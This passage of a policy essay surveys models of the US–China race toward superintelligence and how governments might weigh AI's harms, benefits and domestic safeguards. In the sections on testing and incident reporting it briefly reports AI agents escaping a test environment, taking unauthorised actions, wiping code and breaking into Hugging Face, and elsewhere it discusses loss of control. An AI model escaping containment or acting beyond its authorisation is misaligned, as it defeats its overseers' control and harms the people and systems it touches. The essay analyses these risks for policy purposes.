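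A reader of the essay objected that winning might be as good as disaster would be bad, since the winner could shape the whole future, and that a leader who hoped superintelligence would cure ageing might risk disaster for personal reasons. A larger *W* raises the threshold, so such a leader would stop only if they believed the danger was greater.

Katzke and Futerman also conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, but they start from the assumptions of people who want to race. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. Under these assumptions, a rival has strong reason to attack the project. Losing control of the AI would also be catastrophic, because it could defeat any army. Loss of control would be more likely too, because an advantage that large probably requires AI to improve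 too quickly for safety methods to keep up.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that such a system would make a coup much easier, because the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country as over foreign armies. Racing increases this risk because the government would have to develop the system quickly and secretly, without public debate. The risk of a coup makes winning less valuable to a country that races to protect democracy.

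In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its restrained rival gets 0. With these payoffs, each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. But Katzke and Futerman chose the numbers to represent their argument, so the numbers aren't evidence for it. Another of their examples shows how fragile restraint could be. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control, but that holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China will build it. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build superintelligence despite the danger. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance that China will build it to below 10 percent.

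### When danger fails to restrain anyone

Other models are more pessimistic. In an early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each deciding how much safety to give up for speed. Disaster becomes more likely when the teams are more hostile to each other. It also becomes more likely when they know more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows what it would gain by giving up some safety. Abraham and colleagues note that the model doesn't explain why teams invest in the race.

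*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), a financial economics paper, argues that no disaster is bad enough to stop a race if both sides suffer it equally. Investment theories usually predict that firms will wait when a new technology is very uncertain, because waiting lets them avoid an expensive mistake. Tan argues that a country can't avoid an AI disaster by waiting, because its rival's AI could ruin it too. The expected harm is the same whether a country goes first or second, so it doesn't affect the decision.

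Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying AGI costs 8 and has an 80 percent chance of going well, in which case the country that goes first wins a prize worth 30 and the other gets nothing. The other 20 percent of the time, it causes a disaster in which each country loses 200. The country that goes first expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 200 − 8, or −24. The country that goes second expects −40, because it faces the same disaster without any chance of the prize. So each country wants to go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed AGI. If only the size of the prize changes, going first is better than going second when the prize is worth more than 10, but it is better than neither country deploying only when the prize is worth more than 60. Tan calls the range between 10 and 60 the "suicide region".

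The problem gets worse when a country believes it is safer than its rival. In the example, a country that thinks it has an 80 percent chance of success and its rival only 75 percent would go first even if winning gained it nothing, to keep its riskier rival from going first. The worse it expects a disaster to be, the more eager it is to go first. Tan sees this reasoning in several leaders of AI companies, including Amodei and Musk, who have justified building powerful AI partly by saying they would do it more responsibly than others.

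Tan also doubts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would slow the race, because a higher estimate of the damage would cancel out just as the original estimate did. That is too strong, because an accident could also make governments less confident that deployment will succeed. If their estimate of the chance of success fell from 80 to 40 percent, the prize needed to justify going first would double from 10 to 20. Many prizes would still be large enough.

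The cancellation assumes that if one country holds back, its rival will deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. If the rival would also wait, both countries would have more time for safety research, which reduces the danger in Tan's own model. The result therefore applies to a government that is sure its rival is about to deploy. A government that thinks its rival might wait faces something closer to a trust dilemma. Tan's remedies change the payoffs, either by making whoever deploys first pay privately for a disaster or by sharing the prize. If the two countries shared the prize equally, neither would gain by going first.

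*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage to the choices. The United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but in a game played once, the stable outcome is that each sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible in this model only when the dangers of AI accumulate over time and threaten both countries. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repeated rounds can help countries hold back because they can expect future gains.

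### The gap between leader and follower

Most of these models treat the two countries as equals, although American companies are ahead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race in which one state starts with a lead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which may produce a discovery or cause an accident that harms both. At some unknown point, a discovery brings a breakthrough that benefits the state that made it and hurts the other. The leader can also share some of what it knows.

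The follower in an AI race might, under some conditions, give up the race in return for a steady supply of the leader's older discoveries. The leader would then be sure of reaching the breakthrough first, the follower would get useful technology without paying for the research, and both would suffer fewer accidents. This bargain resembles the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them and received help with civilian nuclear power.

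When ordinary AI advances aren't worth much, a large lead makes such a deal easier, and a follower that is far enough behind either accepts one or drops out. But when ordinary advances are valuable and the breakthrough matters a great deal, a deal may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a deal works only when the follower is two discoveries behind. A follower that is one behind prefers to try to overtake, while a leader that is three ahead no longer fears the follower enough to share anything.

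Raising the stakes can even help, because a leader with more to lose will tolerate a larger gap before it stops sharing. Paying the follower in cash would work less well than sharing knowledge, because the leader would stop paying once it was so far ahead that the follower could no longer threaten to rejoin the race. The follower would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough for its threat to remain credible.

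This result contradicts the view that a bigger American lead is always safer. But it depends on the follower accepting permanent second place, which China might refuse to do if it believed the leader would use the breakthrough to dominate it. Stafford and Trager also measure the lead in discoveries, and nobody knows how many discoveries a three-month lead represents.

### Could a faster race be safer?

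Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues the opposite in the RAND collection. She says the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are, so they assume the worst. She cites the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If this uncertainty causes miscalculation, getting through the period faster could be safer.

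Kreps also expects AGI to help keep the peace. She imagines it as a forecasting tool that could simulate how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side and show leaders consequences they had missed. Rival governments wouldn't have to share their systems, but if they agreed on common ways of testing them, they might make similar predictions about where a crisis was heading.

Kreps's argument applies only to a race in which governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and signs of how much computing power each side is using. But Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy, and Kreps concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays closed. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, developers take more risks when they have better information about their rivals. So openness may prevent a war that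 starts from a misunderstanding and still encourage competitors to cut corners.

Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem. AI companies know how to make their systems more capable, but not how to understand or control them reliably, so faster progress leaves understanding and control further behind. He calls for safety and security standards, with ways for countries to verify each other's compliance.

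Kreps and Brundage also expect different timetables. Writing in 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so she saw decades of suspicion as the alternative to speed. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. AI's rapid progress in programming since then fits Brundage's timetable better. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and going faster would shorten it only slightly while leaving even less time for safety work. Kreps's argument would be stronger if AGI were still decades away.

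### Games with human players

Some researchers study AI races through role-playing rather than calculation. In the game Intelligence Rising, players make decisions for governments and companies as AI develops. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, describes patterns the facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. According to Katzke and Futerman, players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Without a treaty protecting other states' independence, the side that was behind could see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking. Players also negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them robust.

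In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play senior American national security officials who must recommend a response to an AI crisis. The exercises can reveal what an American government has failed to plan for. They are less useful for studying a race, because nobody plays the Chinese government.

The attacks in Intelligence Rising are some evidence that people find preventive war tempting when they believe a rival is about to win. But the designers decided in advance how powerful AI would be, and a winner-takes-all rule makes players desperate. The players also know that nobody will die. Real leaders might be more cautious, or they might face pressures that a short game can't reproduce.

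The mathematical models have a similar weakness, because researchers choose the payoffs. Small changes to these can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, so the models can't establish which one the United States and China are in. They usually treat each country as a single decision-maker, although companies do most of the AI development and may want different things from their governments. Many also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but the evidence from Washington and Beijing suggests they don't.

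A government cannot learn from the models or the role-playing games how much safer AI would become if developers had another six months. The worked example is built on the assumption that care cuts the chance of disaster from 25 to 5 percent. If care actually cut it only from 25 to 24 percent, a government would have little reason to slow down even if it trusted its rival completely.

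## How can a state weigh AI's harms against its benefits?

A government has to choose how fast to develop and adopt AI without knowing how much safer a slower pace would be. It can add up AI's gains and losses year by year, which works for accidents that a country can recover from. For a catastrophe, it can estimate the odds and ask whether the benefits justify the risk. If nobody can estimate the odds, it can look for policies that would work tolerably well in very different futures. All these methods can hide how the benefits and harms are distributed among people.

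### Net benefit

The RAND researcher Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country should aim for the largest net benefit, meaning AI's gains minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. The pentathlon in the title is the five contests that Kahl and Mitre describe. On this view, reaching advanced AI first only starts a long period in which benefits and harms both accumulate.

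Jackson expects that AI will always cause some accidents, an idea that comes from Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. In a system with many interacting parts and little slack, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, so some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. Companies are now putting fast-acting AI agents into systems that already fit this description. Agents have wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information. In a survey of firms that use AI, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

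Between abundance for everyone and human extinction, Jackson describes four scenarios. All of them assume that AI brings large benefits, and they differ only in the costs:

1. Significant net benefit: incidents are mostly small and local, and the gains easily cover them.
2. Small net benefit: incidents are larger or more frequent and job losses cause unrest, but AI is still worth having.
3. Small net cost: damage spreads between industries and perhaps countries, and slightly exceeds the gains.
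4. Significant net cost: the damage is close to catastrophic and far exceeds the gains.

An example with invented numbers shows how a slower country could come out ahead. Country A adopts advanced AI immediately and gains 10 units of benefit a year, but loses 60 percent of that to incidents, which leaves 4. Country B starts three years later and gains the same 10 units a year, but loses 30 percent to incidents, which leaves 7. After seven years each has accumulated 28 units, and after ten years B is ahead by 49 to 40.

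In Jackson's illustration, the runner-up overtakes the winner with costs only 5 percent lower. This is possible because the illustration covers the second and third scenarios, where costs nearly equal benefits. Suppose AI brings gains of 100 a year and costs of 90. A country with 5 percent lower costs keeps 14.5 a year instead of 10, and makes up a three-year delay within ten years. If the costs are only 10, it keeps 90.5 instead of 90, and needs 543 years to catch up. So a small advantage in managing risk matters a great deal only if incidents consume most of AI's gains. By Jackson's account, incidents so far have had fairly low costs and have mostly hurt the people who caused them.

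The example of A and B also assumes that the yearly gains stay the same. Suppose instead that the gains grow with each year of use and B stays three years behind. If they grow by more than about 21 percent a year, B never catches up, although it loses a much smaller share to incidents. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion will expect faster growth than that. Jackson would reply that latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes and don't have to recover the cost of getting there first.

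Damage may also cross borders. If A's incidents do 3 a year of damage to B from the beginning, B keeps only 4 a year once it adopts AI, the same as A, so it stays 21 behind forever. Jackson points out that a country without advanced AI could suffer from other countries' accidents and have no gains to offset them. This is a good reason to invest in resilience, and it also means a country can't protect itself just by waiting.

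To use this method, a government needs estimates of its yearly gains and losses, including losses from AI it doesn't control. Even good estimates would not be enough if AI could cause a catastrophe, because a running total is only useful if gains in later years can make up for the loss.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

How much risk of human extinction should a society accept in return for faster growth? In the simplest model of the Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1 percent for illustration. Society should keep using AI as long as

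*δ* × *v* < *g*

Here *δ* is the yearly risk, *g* is the growth rate, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States *v* is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 by standard estimates and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, another year of AI costs 1 percent × 6, or 6 percent of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10 percent growth it brings, so society should continue. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the cost would be 12 percent and society should stop at once.

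As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose by dying. How soon they should stop depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should continue for 40 years, which would make consumption 55 times as high and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being levels off as people get rich, a common assumption in economics, they should stop much earlier. In one version, they stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

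The same version shows why even infinite wealth might not justify much risk. On its scale, death is worth 0, an average American life today is worth 6, and a life of infinite wealth is worth only 7. A gamble between 7 and 0 is better than a certain 6 only if the chance of death is below one in seven. Ordinary growth would bring some of the gain anyway, which cuts the acceptable risk to about 7 percent.

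Longer lives would justify more risk than greater wealth would, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does. If AI brought 10 percent growth and also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable one-off risk in this version would rise from about 5 percent to 29 percent.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes this argument much further. Bostrom, a philosopher, supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, raising average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Building it immediately would then give people longer lives on average than never building it, if the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 percent.

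Bostrom also considers waiting while safety improves. In his models, it is usually best to go ahead at once if the risk is already low, and mostly best to delay by less than ten years if it is higher. But he counts only people alive today in these models, and he acknowledges that very long delays could be best for someone who also counts all the people who might live in the future.

The acceptable risk therefore ranges from about 2 percent to 97 percent, depending on the assumptions. A later paper by Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. That risk is too high under some of these assumptions and well below the limit under others.

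The later paper, Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will develop AI. American officials value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per head. Jones assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1 percent, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

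Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4 percent of its output by limiting economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Jones's estimates place no value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes in general.

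The case for spending some money on safety is therefore stronger than the case for any particular limit on acceptable risk. Most of Jones's simulations support spending at least 1 percent of output a year. But a government would have to guess how much risk its spending removes, and a bad enough guess could waste billions of dollars.

### Adopting AI gradually

A disaster could fall well short of extinction and still be hard to reverse. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a technology that spreads through the economy and may later turn out to have many harmful uses. The paper puts the chance that this disaster ever happens at 20 percent. If it does happen, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology by then cannot go back to the old one, and the damage in each sector is one to five times the sector's output.

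Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, and after 20 such years the chance falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent. The best plan is therefore to adopt AI first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm, then in the others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points.

If the technology raises growth by 1.8 points, full adoption takes almost 60 years. When the potential damage would exceed the technology's benefits, a better technology calls for more caution because the damage grows with its capabilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. Where the damage would be small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

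Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger by waiting, even if few sectors use the technology. If people discover AI's harms mainly by using it, 40 years of caution could teach them very little. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that this might justify early experiments in a few sectors. Caution can also discourage useful inventions. Gans (2024) cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

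A government could reasonably take the order of adoption from this model and ignore the dates. Using AI to draft routine letters before letting it run a power grid makes sense under many assumptions, but the 40- and 60-year figures depend on numbers chosen mainly to illustrate the argument.

### Delay when there is a rival

Jones, Bostrom, and Acemoglu and Lensman all leave out a rival country that might take the lead while the first one waits. With a rival, delay is worthwhile if

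(fall in catastrophe risk × value at stake) > (benefits forgone + rise in the rival's chance of leading × cost of the rival's lead)

Suppose a delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points but raise the rival's chance of leading by 10. The value at stake is 100, and the benefits forgone are 2. The left side is 0.05 × 100, or 5. If the rival's lead would mean a loss of 20, the right side is 2 + 0.1 × 20, or 4, so the delay is worthwhile. With a loss of 60, the right side rises to 8 and the delay is a mistake. The two sides are equal when the loss is 30.

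Whether AI's benefits outweigh its harms for a state depends heavily on how bad losing the race would be, as in game-theory models of two racing states. Fearon, who trusts nuclear deterrence, would consider losing much less harmful than Aschenbrenner would, who fears permanent dictatorship.

The fall in catastrophe risk may be even harder to estimate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a leading company from the moment AI can do all the company's programming until AI surpasses top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

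In the alternative in Gan's model, the company first puts all its compute into safety research and then repeats the full-speed path. It can avoid falling further behind because its compute quadruples every year. If it starts a year late, it needs only one eighth of its compute, instead of half, to repeat the research, and can use much of the rest for safety. In one version, no advance arrives more than 12 months late and the risk falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have got from the company's AI over five years.

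If delay cut the risk from 75 to 8 percent, it would pass the test above, even if it raised the rival's chance of leading by 50 percentage points and the rival's lead counted as a loss of 100. But the result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan sets a limit on monthly risk close to the 1 percent per company suggested in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Staying within that limit requires safety research to make the final model 57 times less dangerous than it would otherwise be. Gan estimates that this would take at least 17 of the 30 months available, with all compute devoted to safety. If the research is only half as productive, it would take at least 34 months, and the company would have to break either its safety limit or its deadline.

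People who want to slow AI development disagree about how much time they need. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the danger depends on the choices of developers and governments, and rejects the comparison with rolling dice. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland expects that such a long slowdown would require an international agreement.

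A rule may also gain less time than its supporters want. Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research, and hoped this would gain a year or two. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. It estimates that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted would cause a delay of 37 days.

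A loss of control would threaten both countries, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) points out, so a state estimating how much a delay would reduce risk has to include the risk from its rival's AI. If a delay lowers the risk of catastrophe from the state's own AI by 8 points but lets a more reckless rival add 3, the total risk falls by only 5.

The rival's chance of leading may also rise faster the longer a delay lasts. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause under an agreement. In its model, two years of pause could cut the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to under six. A first year of delay might therefore be worthwhile, but a third too risky.

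A country that stops building stronger models may give up fewer benefits than it seems to, because it can keep using the models it has. One of the pauses that Gan examines would devote all of a company's compute to serving its customers. The country would lose the extra value of newer models, which could still be large if the next model would have led to a cure for a common cancer.

### Eight possible worlds

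The delay test requires numerical estimates, and informed people disagree about them so widely that an average may mean little. Analysts call this deep uncertainty. In response, *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) recommends that Washington prepare for the most difficult cases. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) recommends matching American strategy to one of three views: that AGI is imminent, that AI will spread sector by sector, or that it resembles the dot-com bubble.

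Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman think it is dangerous to bet everything on one forecast. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), published in Foreign Affairs, starts from three questions. Will AI progress towards superintelligence, or will it level off and remain uneven, brilliant at coding but poor at judgement? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard for rivals to copy? Is China racing for the frontier, or concentrating on adoption and planning to copy later?

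Two answers to each question make 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, possible worlds. Heavy government-backed spending on frontier models makes sense in some of them and not in others:

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What it implies for frontier spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Perhaps a new Manhattan Project |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | High, but with room to slow down for safety |
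| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | High, with equal attention to defences |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A stronger case for holding back, though China could race in secret |
| Five | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Steady investment, below emergency levels |
| Six | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Little urgency, since the American lead is comfortable |
| Seven | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Enough to match China, but spreading AI matters more |
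| Eight | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Whatever expected sales will support |

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely and test each policy against it. Officials should then check how the policy would do in the most dangerous worlds, and prefer policies that are reversible or work in several worlds. Investment in energy, skilled workers and basic research is useful in most of the worlds. An emergency programme to build superintelligence suits mainly World One.

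The evidence on the second and third questions points away from World One for now. The best Chinese models are only months behind, which suggests that catching up is fairly easy, and Beijing's plans put adoption first. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming World Four or World Eight, even though several Chinese companies want AGI. In either world, the case for an emergency programme depends on the possibility that this reading of China or of the technology is wrong.

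An official can judge that kind of insurance by comparing regrets, meaning how much worse each choice could turn out than the best available one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heavy spending leaves the United States 40 points better off than moderate spending in World One and 10 points worse off in World Eight. The largest possible regret is then 10 points for heavy spending and 40 for moderate spending, so a cautious official would choose heavy spending.

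But the eight worlds don't account for whether people could control superintelligence. Suppose that in an uncontrollable version of World One, heavy spending leaves the country 60 worse off because it brings disaster sooner. The largest possible regret from heavy spending would then be 60, and the cautious official would choose moderate spending. Preparing for the worst can therefore justify either policy, depending on whether the worst case is a Chinese victory or a loss of control. Sullivan and Feldman do discuss loss of control, and suggest also asking whether superintelligence would be beneficial or dangerous if it came within reach. Since heavy spending is meant to bring it within reach, officials should ask that question before they commit the money.

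A policy can also change which world a country is in. Beijing's choice depends partly on how fast it thinks AI is advancing, so an American emergency programme launched in World Two could turn that world into World One.

### Who gains and who pays

Jackson acknowledges leaving out how a country's gains and losses are divided among its people, which can change whether AI's benefits outweigh its harms. Suppose AI raises a business owner's income from $400,000 to $420,000 and cuts a worker's from $40,000 to $30,000. Their combined income rises by $10,000. But if well-being depends on proportional changes in income, as in the more risk-tolerant version of Jones's model, the worker's loss counts about six times as much as the owner's gain, so their combined well-being falls. Jackson's worse scenarios include labour unrest, so losses that don't show up in a national total at first may later harm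 everyone.

Companies that adopt AI often don't bear the harm it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation that could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They conclude that firms will adopt a risky technology too quickly, and that the most harmful uses will sometimes be among the first. A government that takes rapid adoption as proof of net benefit will overlook these harms.

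How the harms and benefits compare also depends on people's age and wealth. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that advanced AI might cure, so old and ill people could die if it is delayed. Young people would lose more years of life in a catastrophe. Jones expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people for the same rate of growth, because extra income benefits them more. Future generations can't express a preference. When Jones gives weight to just one future generation, the same size as the present population, the best level of safety spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of output.

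How the harms and benefits are divided between countries may matter most. Countries outside the race would share in a catastrophe but have no say in how fast the racers go. In the delay example above, a country that put the harm of a Chinese lead at 60 would want the United States to go ahead, while one that put it at 20, as Brazil might, would want the United States to wait.

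## What can a state do at home to limit harm and keep the benefits?

A government can reduce many of AI's harms without slowing its developers much. Protecting models from theft helps a country keep its lead, and good backups help protect a hospital from cyberattacks whichever country's AI the criminal uses. Rules that delay new models do reduce the lead somewhat, so the fear of falling behind China is a stronger objection to them.

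### Testing before release

Testing mainly reduces misuse. Testers find out whether a model can, for example, break into a well-defended network. The developer can then add safeguards or withhold the model.

The US executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary version. Trump had first postponed the order because he feared it would slow American companies. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency write a classified test of cyber capability and set a threshold. The order's 30 days of government access apply only to models above that threshold.

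Skadden's client note *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider allowing for those 30 days in their release plans. That is about a third of the 93-day lag Raschka estimated for the best Chinese open-weight model. But developers can continue their research during that time, so their lead in capability shrinks by much less than their lead in products.

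An OpenAI report provides some evidence that test results influence what a company does. In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early signs that the upcoming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. It cited these signs and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for tighter security and closer monitoring.

The government's own test is much harder to judge. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). In October, Conner was still asking which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that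 the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, check the standards. The centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, though adding another assessor would take more time.

The federal test also covers only cyber capability. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants compulsory tests for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research too.

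A test before release can also come too late, because a model can do harm while it is still unreleased, as one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face did. In the November essay that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes that companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. They could catch problems that pre-release tests miss, but giving more people access would also raise the risk of leaked secrets.

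### Incident reports and liability

Incident reporting helps prevent repeated accidents. When one company reports that its AI agent escaped a test environment, others can check their own test environments for the same weakness. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Anthropic has proposed that a federal law set the same deadline for serious security incidents, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

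Writing a report takes little time away from development, but acting on what went wrong can take much more. Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that it was the second of the leading companies to disclose such a pause. These pauses show that incidents can change a company's plans, but they are weaker evidence for compulsory reporting, because a company usually knows about its own accidents already and reporting is mainly useful to others.

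Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful even where no regulator has written a rule, because the developer has to pay for harm its carelessness causes to other people. Amodei wants federal safety rules to leave this liability intact, so that a company that followed every rule would still have to pay if it failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but both think liability is not enough by itself.

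Liability is a weak deterrent against the largest harms because a company can't pay more than it has. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could cover at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to prevent the damage. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Liability can also deter useful products, as a 35 percent fall in patents on medical implants suggests. It works best for harms that are common, traceable and small enough to compensate.

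### Theft, early access and stronger networks

Security against theft is the easiest measure to justify in a race. A thief who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a rival government that steals them gets the benefit of the research without paying for it. Protecting the weights reduces misuse and lengthens the country's lead. It slows research somewhat, because fewer researchers can work freely with the best models. Similar controls can also help keep a model from escaping the developer's systems on its own.

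Nobody outside the companies can say how much theft better security prevents, so the case for it depends on how much could be lost.

Early access gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. Suppose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get a model 30 days before its release, and open-weight models match its cyber skills four to seven months after release, the lag AISI measured in July. The partners then have roughly five to eight months before anyone can download an equivalent, though some attackers will get around the original model's safeguards sooner.

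Early access makes ordinary customers wait longer. It also risks favouritism, because the June order contains no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. A small water company might need early access more than a large bank but have fewer contacts in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria. The order also provides for a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity and more defensive tools for state and local authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

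These tools help only if somebody uses them. Britain's National Audit Office concluded that basic security practice could have prevented the damage from the 2017 WannaCry attack, which used no AI and disrupted about a third of England's health trusts. Hospitals can install updates promptly, separate medical equipment from office computers, keep backups offline and practise working without their main systems. These measures take money and staff time but don't slow AI development. They also protect against criminals who use Chinese open-weight models, which American release rules can't restrict.

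### Helping firms and agencies adopt AI

Subsidies, training and better government purchasing increase AI's benefits, and they can also reduce harm if they include teaching people to use AI safely. Suppose a country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 30 percent of that to incidents, which leaves 70. Raising adoption by a tenth at the same loss rate would leave 77, cutting losses to 25 percent would leave 75, and doing both would leave 82.5.

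The numbers are invented, and rapid adoption could easily raise the share lost to incidents. Ding's historical cases support spending on engineering education and common standards, but those cases concern machine tools and chemicals. No comparable study yet shows which adoption policies work best for AI.

Workers also have more reason to accept AI if they share in the gains. Anthropic's economic proposals, which Axios summarises, include wage insurance, capital accounts and a larger safety net. These might reduce the unrest that Jackson includes among AI's harms, though they would not prevent an accident.

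### What three governments can require

The European Union has the strongest formal powers over advanced models. China controls what its companies offer to the public, while the United States still relies on state laws and voluntary federal testing.

| | What developers must do | What authorities can do | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Publish safety frameworks and test results under California and New York law; federal testing is voluntary | Enforce the state laws; the June order creates no federal licence | Draft bills would add federal powers and override some state laws |
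| European Union | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models | Inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers | The Commission may open its first investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI |
| China | File algorithms, undergo security assessments and follow content rules for public services | Order a service to stop | Beijing is preparing further AI legislation and safety standards |

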